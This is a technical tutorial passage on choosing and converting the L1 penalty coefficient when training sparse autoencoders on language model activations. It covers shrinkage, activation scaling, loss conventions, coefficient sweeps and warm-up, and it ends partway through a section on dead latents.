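# Choosing the L1 coefficient for a sparse autoencoder

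## What the L1 coefficient controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internals of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. In the standard version, the training loss includes a penalty for using the dictionary, and whoever trains the SAE chooses the strength of that penalty, called the L1 coefficient or λ. A higher λ gives sums of fewer directions, which lose more of the original state.

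### Activations and why researchers decompose them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations must contain whatever the model has inferred about the text so far, such as the language, the topic and the likely next word.

Looking at one neuron at a time works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), whose SAE design later papers used as their baseline, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper favours an explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. This works because only a few properties are present at any one token.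 A property represented this way is called a feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the hypothesis that an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. An SAE is meant to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. In their main dictionary, which had 4,096 entries, one entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that entry was active, and they found no neuron that responded to Arabic in the same way.

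### The ReLU SAE and its loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it reconstructs. Each hidden unit is a latent. For an activation x, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f holds one non-negative number per latent, the latent's activation, and in a sparse code most of these are zero. The decoder then computes

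x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is b plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Many papers also call latents "features", which blurs the difference between a latent, which SAE training produces, and a feature of the network under study. A given latent may not match any feature.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over tokens:

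||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Averaged over tokens, this distance is the mean squared error (MSE). The formula sums the error over the dimensions of x, but some code also divides by the number of dimensions, which changes the effect of a given λ. The second term, ||f||₁, is the sum of the latent activations, and λ is the amount each unit of that sum adds to the loss.

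Users mostly care about L0, the average number of latents active per token. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training cannot minimise L0 by ordinary gradient descent, because a count is not differentiable. A tiny change to a weight nearly always leaves the count the same, so there is no slope to follow. The sum of activations does have a slope, so training uses it in place of the count. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) call it an imperfect approximation in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

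The loss works only if the decoder columns can't grow freely. Halving every latent activation and doubling every column of D leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero without switching off any latent. Both Bricken et al. and Rajamanoharan et al. therefore fix the length of every decoder column at one.

### Threshold and subtraction

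Suppose the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. Set the decoder bias b to zero, and let the activation be an exact sum of these directions with non-negative strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. The squared distance then splits into one piece per direction, and the loss for this activation becomes

Σ [(sᵢ − fᵢ)² + λfᵢ]

No latent's piece depends on any other's, so each can be minimised alone. The slope of one piece with respect to f is −2(s − f) + λ, which is zero at f = s − λ/2. Where s is smaller than λ/2 that value would be negative, ReLU rules it out, and the best remaining choice is zero. Hence

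f = max(0, s − λ/2)

A ReLU encoder can compute this exactly if the rows of E copy the decoder directions and every entry of c is −λ/2. This rule, called soft thresholding, is older than SAEs. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) gives it, with the same λ/2, as the solution for removing noise from a signal in an orthonormal basis. The paper's version also covers negative coefficients, which a ReLU latent cannot have.

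So λ has two effects. It sets a threshold, removing any feature weaker than λ/2 from the code, and it lowers the activation of every remaining feature by λ/2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. It does not make the code sparser, because an active latent adds one to L0 whatever the size of its activation. In an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a single feature of strength 1 has an activation of one half when λ = 1. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, derives the same constant subtraction for a feature that is either on or off, and shows that it does not depend on how often the feature is on.

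Take an activation with four features, of strengths 3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and apply the rule at four values of λ.

| λ | Latent activations | L0 | Squared error | Part due to shrinkage | Part due to dropped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9, 1.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.7, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1.2 | 2.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.98 | 2.25 | 1.73 |

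This small sweep uses the same data with several values of λ and gives two numbers for each. As expected, the sparser codes are less accurate. Less obviously, shrinkage causes more than half of the error in every row. If the same latents had their true strengths, the errors would be 0, 0.04, 0.29 and 1.73.

L0 also falls in jumps, dropping each time λ passes twice the strength of a feature, here at 0.4, 1, 2.4 and 6. Between those points, raising λ only shrinks the surviving activations further. Going from λ = 1.2 to λ = 2.3, for example, leaves L0 at 2 but raises the error from 1.01 to about 2.9. In practice, averaging over millions of tokens smooths out the jumps, but how quickly L0 falls at a given λ still depends on the strengths of the features, which nobody knows before training.

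### What changes in a trained SAE

The shrinkage in this calculation also occurs in real SAEs. Gao and colleagues tested for it by keeping the set of active latents on each input fixed and re-optimising only their values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents per token and have no penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. With about four latents active in each SAE, refitting raised the L1 activations by 22.5% and removed 91% of the squared error, while the average TopK activation changed by 0.05%.

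Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that L1 SAEs trained on language models produce reconstructions that are too small, and that the shrinkage grows with λ. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports average reconstruction lengths of 84% to 89% of the original in five of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model. Those percentages probably overstate the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty a little, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that an SAE with any remaining error tends to produce reconstructions shorter than its inputs even without a downward bias.

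The formula fits individual latents less well. The Alignment Forum post reports retraining its SAEs' decoders without the penalty and measuring how much each latent's contribution grew. Weak latents grew the most proportionally, as a constant subtraction predicts (the correlation with the logarithm of strength was −0.71). But frequent latents also grew more than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79, where the formula predicts no relation. At least one assumption of the simple case must therefore fail, and there are several candidates.

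The L1 coefficient λ affects the dictionary directions as well as the activations, because training learns both. Consider two perpendicular features that always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents, each with activation 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ, so merging the features lowers the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found evidence that L1 training produces worse directions in practice. They took trained L1 SAEs, froze the directions and learned a correction to the activations alone. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap remained between these SAEs and their own Gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only to the decision whether a latent is on. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from better directions.

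When a dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so the same activation can have several decompositions of similar quality. The L1 penalty favors the one with the smallest sum of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In many language models, one direction carries most of the variance of the activations. An SAE can reconstruct it with one well-aligned latent, or with several poorly aligned ones whose errors cancel. The second way needs more total activation, which a TopK SAE does not penalize.

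The L1 coefficient can change which latents an SAE learns while barely changing L0 or the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64 to 63.5, and the error changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored between 95% and 100% on the same measure of reappearance in all eight models compared.

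Finally, the formula holds when each activation exactly minimizes the loss. With an overlapping dictionary, finding those activations takes a new search for every input, called sparse coding. An SAE instead uses a single pass through its encoder, which can introduce errors. For example, suppose only one feature is present, at strength 3, a second latent's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that feature's direction, and λ is 0.6. The exact solution gives the first latent an activation of 2.7 and the second zero. An encoder that only copied the decoder directions and subtracted 0.3 would give the second latent an activation of 1.2, even though its feature is absent.

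Training can reduce such false alarms by tilting the encoder's rows away from their neighbours, and Bricken and colleagues observed this tilt in their SAEs. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. But no tilt works for every combination of features. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active together, an encoder of this form cannot find the best sparse code for some inputs, even where that code is recoverable in principle.

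Bricken and colleagues accepted the encoder's weaker search partly on purpose. A stronger search might find features in the activations that the model cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles the model's own layers. The L0 of a trained SAE counts the latents its encoder activates, which can include some that an exact search would have left off.

### Choosing λ without knowing L0

λ is an awkward way to control L0, because the user sets λ before training and learns L0 only afterward. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* used a coefficient of 0.002 for all six layers of Pythia-70m and got L0 values from 13 to 81. In Bal's toy model, raising λ by a factor of 33, from 0.003 to 0.1, cut L0 only from 14.7 to 4.4. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, describes the relation between λ and L0 as nonlinear and different for each model.

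*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a search for a coefficient that would give an L0 between 20 and 50 on unfamiliar data, the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. A coefficient of 0.0002 gave an L0 of 7,941, 0.1 gave 2,957, and 10 gave 7.5. After the data was rescaled, 0.15 gave 31.4, which was within the target range. Even then, L0 did not always fall as the coefficient rose. It increased from 42.9 to 53.2 when the coefficient went from 0.08 to 0.12, probably because of noise between training runs.

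Hitting a target L0 is easier than getting the meaningful latents the user wants, and neither L0 nor MSE measures whether latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE that assigns a separate latent to every possible direction of the activation, uses exactly one per token and reconstructs perfectly. It would have the best possible L0 and MSE but reveal nothing about the model.

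MSE can also be misleading because directions with large variance dominate it. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that captured 99.96% of the variance of the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the single direction with the most variance. The arithmetic behind this gap doesn't depend on how an SAE enforces sparsity, so MSE could be misleading in the same way for an L1 SAE trained on the same activations.

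Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with an L0 in the hundreds could score better on it than sparser ones. They ended up reading latents by hand, with reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models as supporting evidence. SAEBench, a later benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve results on more practical tests.

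Many recent SAEs control L0 without an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs set it directly, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a cut-off for each latent and penalise the number of active latents. The L1 version remains a common baseline, and in 2026 Delisle and Tan, *SynthSAEBench* and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* all included it alongside newer designs.

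## Activation scale and loss conventions

A λ copied from a paper often gives a very different L0 from the one the paper reports, because its effect depends on the norm of the activation vectors and on whether the code sums or averages each of the two loss terms. Papers and libraries differ on both points, so the same penalty can appear as 5 in one configuration file and as 0.0065 in another.

### The scaling rule

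Suppose we multiply every activation in the training data by a positive factor r. An SAE can follow this change exactly if it keeps its encoder and decoder matrices and multiplies both of its biases by r. ReLU passes a positive factor straight through, so every latent activation grows by r, and so does the reconstruction. The squared error therefore grows by r², but the sum of latent activations grows only by r. With a new coefficient λ′, the loss on the scaled data is

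r²||x − x̂||² + λ′r||f||₁ = r² ( ||x − x̂||² + (λ′/r)||f||₁ )

The factor r² doesn't change which SAE minimises the loss, and the bracket is the original loss with coefficient λ′/r. So the best SAE stays the same, apart from the change of units, if λ′ = rλ. For example, if the activations are ten times longer, λ must be ten times larger.

Under soft thresholding, λ also has to scale with the activations to keep the same latents active. With features of strengths 3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2 and λ = 1.2, the threshold is 0.6 and two latents are active. If the strengths grow tenfold to 30, 12, 5 and 2 and λ stays at 1.2, all four features clear the threshold. Raising λ to 12 raises the threshold to 6 and brings L0 back to two.

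The rule describes the minimum of the loss, but training may not reach that minimum equally well at every scale. The step size of Adam, the usual optimiser, depends mostly on the learning rate, so biases that must change r times as much may take longer to converge. Gao and colleagues note that in theory the decoder bias needs a learning rate proportional to the norm of the data, but they found that a very wide range of learning rates worked about equally well.

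A TopK SAE has no λ, and rescaling the data doesn't change which latents are largest. A JumpReLU SAE with a penalty on the number of active latents needs its coefficient multiplied by r² when the data is scaled by r, because the squared error grows by a factor of r² and the count stays the same.

### Converting a coefficient

The same reasoning applies to different ways of writing the loss. Only the balance between its two terms matters, so code that divides the error by a constant needs λ divided by the same constant. The table below starts from a loss that sums the squared error over the d activation dimensions and the L1 term over the m latents, for inputs with a mean norm of √d. The last column converts λ = 5 for d = 768, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, and m = 12,288.

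| Convention in the new code | Multiply λ by | λ = 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Error averaged over dimensions | 1/d | 0.0065 |
| L1 term averaged over latents | m | 61,440 |
| Both averaged | m/d | 80 |
| Factor of ½ on the error | ½ | 2.5 |
| Inputs scaled to mean norm 1 | 1/√d | 0.18 |
| Error averaged over dimensions, inputs at mean norm 1 | 1/(d√d) | 0.00023 |
| Unscaled inputs with mean norm N | N/√d | 18 for N = 100 |
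| L1 term weighted by decoder norms, in place of unit-length columns | 1 | 5 |

When several conventions differ, their conversion factors multiply, and converting in the other direction means dividing by them. Averaging over the tokens in a batch needs no correction if the code averages both loss terms.

Mistakes in activation scale or loss convention are large enough to catch before training. For example, the loss may be the squared error summed over dimensions plus λ times the sum of the latent activations, with unit-norm decoder columns. Starting from an all-zero code, turning on a latent can then lower the loss only if the activation minus the decoder bias has a projection greater than λ/2 onto that latent's decoder direction. This projection can't exceed the norm of the bias-subtracted activation, so if λ/2 is greater than that norm, the best code is all zeros for any dictionary.

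At λ = 5 and a mean norm of √768, or about 27.7, the threshold of 2.5 is 9% of a typical activation's length, which is reasonable. Copying the 5 into code that scales inputs to mean norm 1 makes the threshold 2.5 times the length of a typical activation, and nearly every latent switches off. Copying 0.0065 into code that sums the error gives a threshold of about 0.003, which removes almost nothing, so the SAE is dense.

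A reconstruction MSE measured on inputs scaled by r also has to be divided by r² before it can be compared with an MSE on the original activations.

### Where λ = 5 comes from

The value 5 became a common starting point through Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team. The April notes give this recipe:

- Multiply the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the mean norm of the activations is √d.
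- Sum the squared error over dimensions and average it over examples.
- Weight each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, which then needs no fixed length.
- Raise λ linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training.

In the notes, the team calls 5 "a reasonable default" for that final value without deriving it, and asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The team says it ultimately picks whichever coefficients produce the most useful features for later analysis.

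The scaling was meant to give one value of λ the same effect across language models of different sizes, but it did so only roughly. Anthropic reports results for three sets of activations from small models, using autoencoders with 131,072 latents. At λ = 5, L0 was 39 for the neurons of a one-layer model, 70 for neurons in the second layer of a four-layer model, and 33 for that second layer's residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to). At λ = 2, L0 ranged from 82 to 264. L0 at a fixed normalised λ therefore varied by a factor of about two or three on these models, so a λ from another model is good enough for a first guess, but a sweep is still needed.

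Using √d as the target also assumes that, at a fixed λ, wider models should have a lower threshold relative to their mean norm. At λ = 5 the threshold is 9% of the mean norm when d is 768, but only 4% when d is 4,096. That would suit wider models if they spread their activations over more features, each a smaller share of the total. Scaling to mean norm 1 instead keeps the threshold at the same share of the norm for every d. The two conventions are equivalent at any single d once λ is converted, but the conversion depends on d. A λ of 0.18 at mean norm 1 corresponds to 5 on Anthropic's scale when d is 768 and to about 11.5 when d is 4,096. Anthropic's table covers only small models, so it is weak evidence for either choice.

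SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, has adopted the recipe. The main example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* sets the L1 coefficient to 5 together with an option called "expected_average_only_in", which applies the dataset-wide scaling. There are a few ways to go wrong when copying from its documentation:

- An older reference page for SAELens describes this option as dividing activations by their average norm, which would give a mean norm of 1. The code on the same page multiplies by √d as well. Anyone who reimplements the description and keeps λ = 5 makes the penalty √d times too strong.
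- The defaults on that older page were a λ of 0.001 and no normalisation. Converting between 0.001 and 5 requires the mean norm of the raw activations, which differs for every model and layer.
- The tutorial's shorter example for L1 SAEs has a coefficient of 5.0 but shows no normalisation setting.
- Its JumpReLU examples also use 5.0, but there the coefficient multiplies a penalty based on how many latents are active. The matching number is a coincidence of notation, and neither value tells us anything about the other.

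### One factor for the dataset or one per token

OpenMOSS's *Models*, the documentation of another SAE library, lists three ways to scale activations to an average norm of √d. The library can compute the scaling factor once from a sample of the dataset, separately for each batch, or separately for each token. The dataset-wide factor is the default, and because it is fixed, the user can fold it into the SAE's weights after training. The SAE then accepts raw activations, and its latent activations are in the model's original units.

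Scaling all activations by one dataset-wide factor preserves their relative lengths. If one token's activation is ten times longer than another's, it stays ten times longer. The longer activation exceeds the threshold more easily, so it tends to use more latents. It also contributes up to a hundred times as much squared error for the same relative accuracy, so the dictionary fits long activations more closely than short ones.

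Per-token normalisation removes both effects. Scaling a token of norm N to a fixed norm R multiplies its activation by R/N. By the scaling rule, this is equivalent to keeping the original activation, using a coefficient of λN/R, and multiplying the token's whole loss by R²/N². (The equivalence is not quite exact, because the SAE's biases can't adjust to each token.) Activations with larger norms therefore get a proportionally higher L1 coefficient and lose their extra weight in training. In the four-feature example, a second token with the same mix of features at ten times the strength would have an L0 of four under a dataset-wide factor that keeps the first token's L0 at two. Under per-token normalisation, both would have the same L0.

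With per-token scaling, the latents no longer carry any information about the activation's original length. SAELens has a per-token option that multiplies the reconstruction by that length, so the length bypasses the SAE. Whether losing this information matters depends on what the SAE is used for. Gao and colleagues defend per-token scaling because the model itself normalises its residual stream before using it. They also subtract the mean of each activation's entries from that activation, which removes the direction in which all entries are equal. This is separate from subtracting the dataset's mean activation, which the decoder bias can do.

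Their paper also shows how hard it can be to recover a convention from the text. It describes the inputs as having unit norm, but two details suggest that the norm was really near √d:

- One latent in their GPT-2 SAEs typically has an activation between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a context. With a decoder column of length one, that latent alone would add a vector more than 14 times as long as a unit-norm input. For an input of norm 27.7 the value is unremarkable.
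- Their ReLU baselines used L1 coefficients from 0.0017 to 0.017, with an error term divided by a constant computed at the start of training. If the inputs had norm √768 and the constant was close to their total variance, the sweep covered at most about 1.3 to 13 on Anthropic's scale. With unit-norm inputs it would have reached only about 0.5, and in Anthropic's table even λ = 2 gave L0 values above 80.

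"Unit norm" probably meant that each coordinate had a typical size of one. A reader who took the phrase literally and reused the coefficients would get far too weak a penalty.

First tokens matter for scaling more generally, because their activations can have far larger norms than the rest. Gao and colleagues believe that one of the main effects of their normalisation was to reduce the importance of first-token positions. Scaling the whole dataset by one factor does not reduce it, and the large first-token norms also distort the factor. If each context has 64 tokens, the first with norm 3,000 and the others with norm 100, the mean norm is about 145. The ordinary tokens then end up at 69% of the target norm, where λ = 5 has the same effect on them as λ = 7.3 would at the target norm.

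The distortion is worse if the code averages squared norms. Anthropic did this for its SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, setting the average squared norm equal to the dimension. With the same invented numbers, the root of the average squared norm is 388, and λ = 5 would have the effect of λ = 19 on ordinary tokens. The two definitions give nearly the same factor when all tokens have similar norms, so the distribution of norms is worth checking before relying on either. Excluding the first position when computing the factor avoids this problem, but the SAE still has to reconstruct the first-position tokens if they stay in the training data.

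### One λ across many layers

People often train SAEs on every layer of a model with the same λ, so differences in activation scale become differences in sparsity. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, reports this for GPT-2 small. Its baseline runs trained L1 SAEs on the MLP outputs (what each layer's neurons add to the residual stream) of all layers at once, with λ close to 0.001. Both L0 and the L1 term differed greatly between layers. Activations were longer in deeper layers, and layers with longer activations tended to have higher L0, as the scaling rule predicts for a fixed λ. The trend was loose, and the author was not satisfied with the linear fit.

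The post then tests a modified SAE that bounds the latent activations and divides the error by the layer's squared mean norm. The positive relation between input norm and L0 disappeared, but L0 still rose and then fell with depth. The modified SAE also used a different activation function and added noise, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of scale. Scale is probably not the only difference between layers, though. Features may also differ in number and relative strength, which rescaling can't correct.

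*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, reports a more extreme range of scales. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The study applied it to Gemma-2-9B, where d is 3,584, and trained SAEs on the resulting activation differences. For the smallest adapter, the mean norm of these differences rose from 18 at layer 5 to 61 at layer 18 and 321 at layer 38. Someone training an SAE on the raw differences would have to multiply λ by almost 18 to apply the same relative penalty at layer 38 as at layer 5.

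The study searched for a coefficient at layer 5 only, first on raw differences and then on differences divided by their mean norm. It calls this RMS normalisation, but the formula averages the norms, not their squares. The table gives all seven runs. The third and last columns convert the raw runs to the normalised scale by dividing λ by 18.13 and the error by 18.13².

| λ as reported | Inputs | λ at mean norm 1 | L0 | Error as reported | Error at mean norm 1 |
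|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | raw | 0.00001 | 7,941 | 0.00029 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | raw | 0.006 | 2,957 | 0.00169 | 0.000005 |
| 0.08 | normalised | 0.08 | 42.9 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 0.12 | normalised | 0.12 | 53.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.15 | normalised | 0.15 | 31.4 | 0.000022 | 0.000022 |
| 5 | raw | 0.28 | 14.5 | 0.00729 | 0.000022 |
| 10 | raw | 0.55 | 7.5 | 0.01127 | 0.000034 |

After conversion, the raw and normalised runs fall on roughly one curve. The reported errors are several hundred times lower with normalisation almost entirely because the units changed. Once converted, the errors at λ = 5 on raw inputs and λ = 0.15 on normalised inputs are the same.

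The preprint calls normalisation critical because, without it, coefficients in the usual range of 0.0001 to 0.01 could not enforce sparsity. I expect a raw λ of about 2.7 would have worked just as well at layer 5, but the search tried no values between 0.1 and 5.

The scaling rule gives a matching coefficient of about 48 at layer 38. Normalisation helped here mainly by letting the study use a coefficient of 0.15 for all 24 of its SAEs, across six layers and four adapter sizes.

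If the code follows the printed loss, which sums the error over dimensions, a coefficient of 0.15 on activations with mean norm 1 corresponds to about 9 on Anthropic's scale. The coefficient of 0.08 corresponds to about 4.8, and the run that used it had an L0 of 42.9, within the range of 33 to 70 that Anthropic found at λ = 5. This agreement may be partly coincidence, since the run used differences between two models' activations, which are unusual data. The reported errors also look like averages over dimensions, so the code may not match the printed loss exactly.

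The run at 0.12 doesn't fit the curve. Its L0 is unexpectedly high, and its error is larger than that of the run at 0.15 even though it uses more latents. Each setting had a single run of three epochs, and the preprint lists a learning rate only for the run at λ = 5, so something other than λ may have varied. The SAEs were trained on only about a million token vectors, from adapters fine-tuned on one dataset with one random seed. The table is good evidence that a coefficient can be off by orders of magnitude when the scale is wrong, but its results are too noisy to justify a choice between 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15.

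## Running a sweep of the coefficient

Even in the right units, a λ borrowed from another model can give an L0 two or three times too high or too low. The usual remedy is to run a sweep, which means training several SAEs that differ only in λ, measuring the L0 of each, and then training the most promising ones in full.

### From pilots to finalists

A sweep starts with a fixed model, layer, text, dictionary width and normalisation. Changing any of these changes the L0 that a given λ produces, so a new layer or width needs a new sweep. Since all the runs read the same activations, computing and storing them once can save a lot of time. SAELens has a tool for this, though the stored files can be very large. Measuring every SAE's L0 on the same text, held back from training, also helps.

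Next, run short pilots at widely spaced values, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 on Anthropic's scale, until one L0 lies above the range you want and another lies below it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05 for L1 SAEs on Pythia-70M. The largest value is 100 times the smallest, which is wide enough for a first search. (The grid runs from about 0.5 to 50 on Anthropic's scale if the code averages the error over dimensions, as the paper's reported errors suggest.)

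A forum post on SAEs for a one-layer language model, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, uses a much narrower set: 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. These values are small because the post averages the squared error over the SAE's input dimensions. In code that sums the error over 2,048 inputs, for instance, they would become about 16, 25 and 33. Three values within a factor of two suit someone who already knows roughly which coefficient will work, but they'd make a poor first search.

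Once the pilots bracket the target, the sweep can cover the range between them with values spaced at equal ratios. Five values from 3 to 10 would be 3, 4.1, 5.5, 7.4 and 10, each about 35% above the last.

The last step is to train SAEs at full length with the two or three most promising coefficients, using more than one random seed for each. Reconstruction can vary between seeds even when L0 barely does. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a modified L1 SAE on Pythia-70M with three seeds and got L0 values between 33.7 and 34.1, but explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces) ranged from 0.696 to 0.759. With one seed per λ, chance could make the wrong coefficient look best. *SynthSAEBench* uses five seeds at every L0, which is practical on synthetic data, where one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train. On language models, running that many seeds often takes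 too much compute, so it makes sense to save them for the last few candidates.

### Interpolating between runs

Over a short range, L0 tends to fall by a similar proportion each time λ rises by a given proportion. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the points then lie near a straight line, and two pilots are enough to estimate the λ for a target L0. If λ₁ gave L₁ and λ₂ gave L₂, the estimate λ* for a target L* is

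log λ* = log λ₁ + (log λ₂ − log λ₁) × (log L₁ − log L*) / (log L₁ − log L₂)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose λ = 3 gives an L0 of 90, λ = 10 gives 24, and the target is 40. Interpolating linearly between the logarithms of λ and L0 gives λ* = 3 × (10/3)^0.61, or about 6.3, where the exponent is ln(90/40) / ln(90/24). Interpolating λ and L0 directly would give 8.3, where the L0 predicted by the logarithmic line is only 29.

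Anthropic's April 2024 results include L0 for real L1 SAEs at λ = 2, 5 and 10. As a test, the table shows L0 at λ = 5 as predicted from L0 at λ = 2 and 10.

| Activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 10 | Predicted L0 at λ = 5 | Measured L0 at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one-layer model | 99.6 | 20.1 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| Neurons, four-layer model | 264.0 | 26.5 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 81.6 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 33.2 |

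The prediction is within about 3% for both sets of neurons but 31% too low for the residual stream, where L0 fell much faster between λ = 5 and λ = 10 than between λ = 2 and λ = 5. A fivefold gap in λ is too wide to interpolate across reliably without a run in the middle.

### What to hold fixed

The learning rate affects L0 too. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports that with lower learning rates, latents died more slowly but L0 seemed to settle at a higher value, and the SAE didn't preserve more of the language model's performance. The author stopped those runs early and isn't confident in the result. Still, comparing two runs is a poor way to test the effect of λ if their learning rates also differ.

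The best learning rate may also depend on λ. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore searches over both when training ReLU SAEs on vision models, using six values of one and four of the other, or 24 runs for every setting. A compromise that takes fewer runs is to tune the learning rate at one λ in the middle of the bracket, keep it for the sweep, and then try a neighbouring learning rate on the shortlisted λ values.

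Training length also matters, and it can change L0 without noticeably changing the loss. Anthropic describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the MSE and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. That comparison changes both width and training length, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But anyone who halves the width after a sweep and uses the saved compute to train longer should expect to measure L0 again.

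Many recipes also raise λ gradually from zero at the start of training, which is called warm-up. Published recipes differ a lot in how long the warm-up lasts.

| Recipe | λ | Warm-up of λ | Learning rate | Tokens or samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2, 5, 10 | first 5% | 0.00005 by default, falling to zero over the last 20% | 819 million |
| *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* | 0.008, 0.012, 0.016 | none described | 0.0012 | about 245 million |
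| Chaudhry and colleagues | 0.0005 to 0.05 | none described | 0.001 | 205 million |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | several, from a grid | all of training | several, each falling to zero | 100 million |
| *SynthSAEBench* | adjusted during training | first third | 0.0003, falling to zero over the final third | 200 million |

With a 5% warm-up, the SAE spends 95% of training at the λ in the configuration file. If the warm-up lasts for all of training, the SAE reaches that λ only at the last step, and the average λ over the run is half that value. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) limits warm-up to 100 million tokens so that the penalty stays constant for most of training. Someone reusing a λ should also copy the warm-up.

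### Why early L0 readings mislead

L0 a tenth of the way through a full-length run can be far from its final value, so a reading that looks wrong at that point may not be a good reason to stop the run. Halfway through a warm-up to λ = 5, the SAE is training at λ = 2.5, so L0 will probably be higher than its final value. The directions of the latents keep changing even after warm-up. *Sparse but Wrong* experiments with changing L0 during training and finds that the overlap between decoder directions takes many steps to respond.

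Some recipes also restart dead latents partway through training, a step called resampling. The post on one-layer models does this at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each time, L0 jumps, then quickly falls back to slightly above its old level. Measuring L0 just after a restart would make λ look too low.

A pilot should therefore be a complete small run, with the warm-up and learning-rate decay squeezed into fewer steps. Its L0 may still differ from that of a full run, but pilots are probably more reliable for estimating how L0 changes with λ than for estimating L0 itself. Suppose the full run at λ = 6.3 in the invented example ends with an L0 of 33 instead of the predicted 40. Across the pilots, L0 was roughly proportional to λ^-1.1. If the same relationship holds for full runs, raising L0 from 33 to 40 requires multiplying λ by (33/40)^(1/1.1), or 0.84, which gives 5.3.

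### How latents die

A dead latent never or almost never activates. A high λ can cause this, and so can a moderate λ applied at full strength from the first step.

Let λ be the L1 coefficient and r the part of the activation that the SAE has not yet reconstructed. Gradient descent strengthens an active latent only on inputs where the projection of r onto the latent's decoder direction is greater than λ/2, and weakens it on the others.

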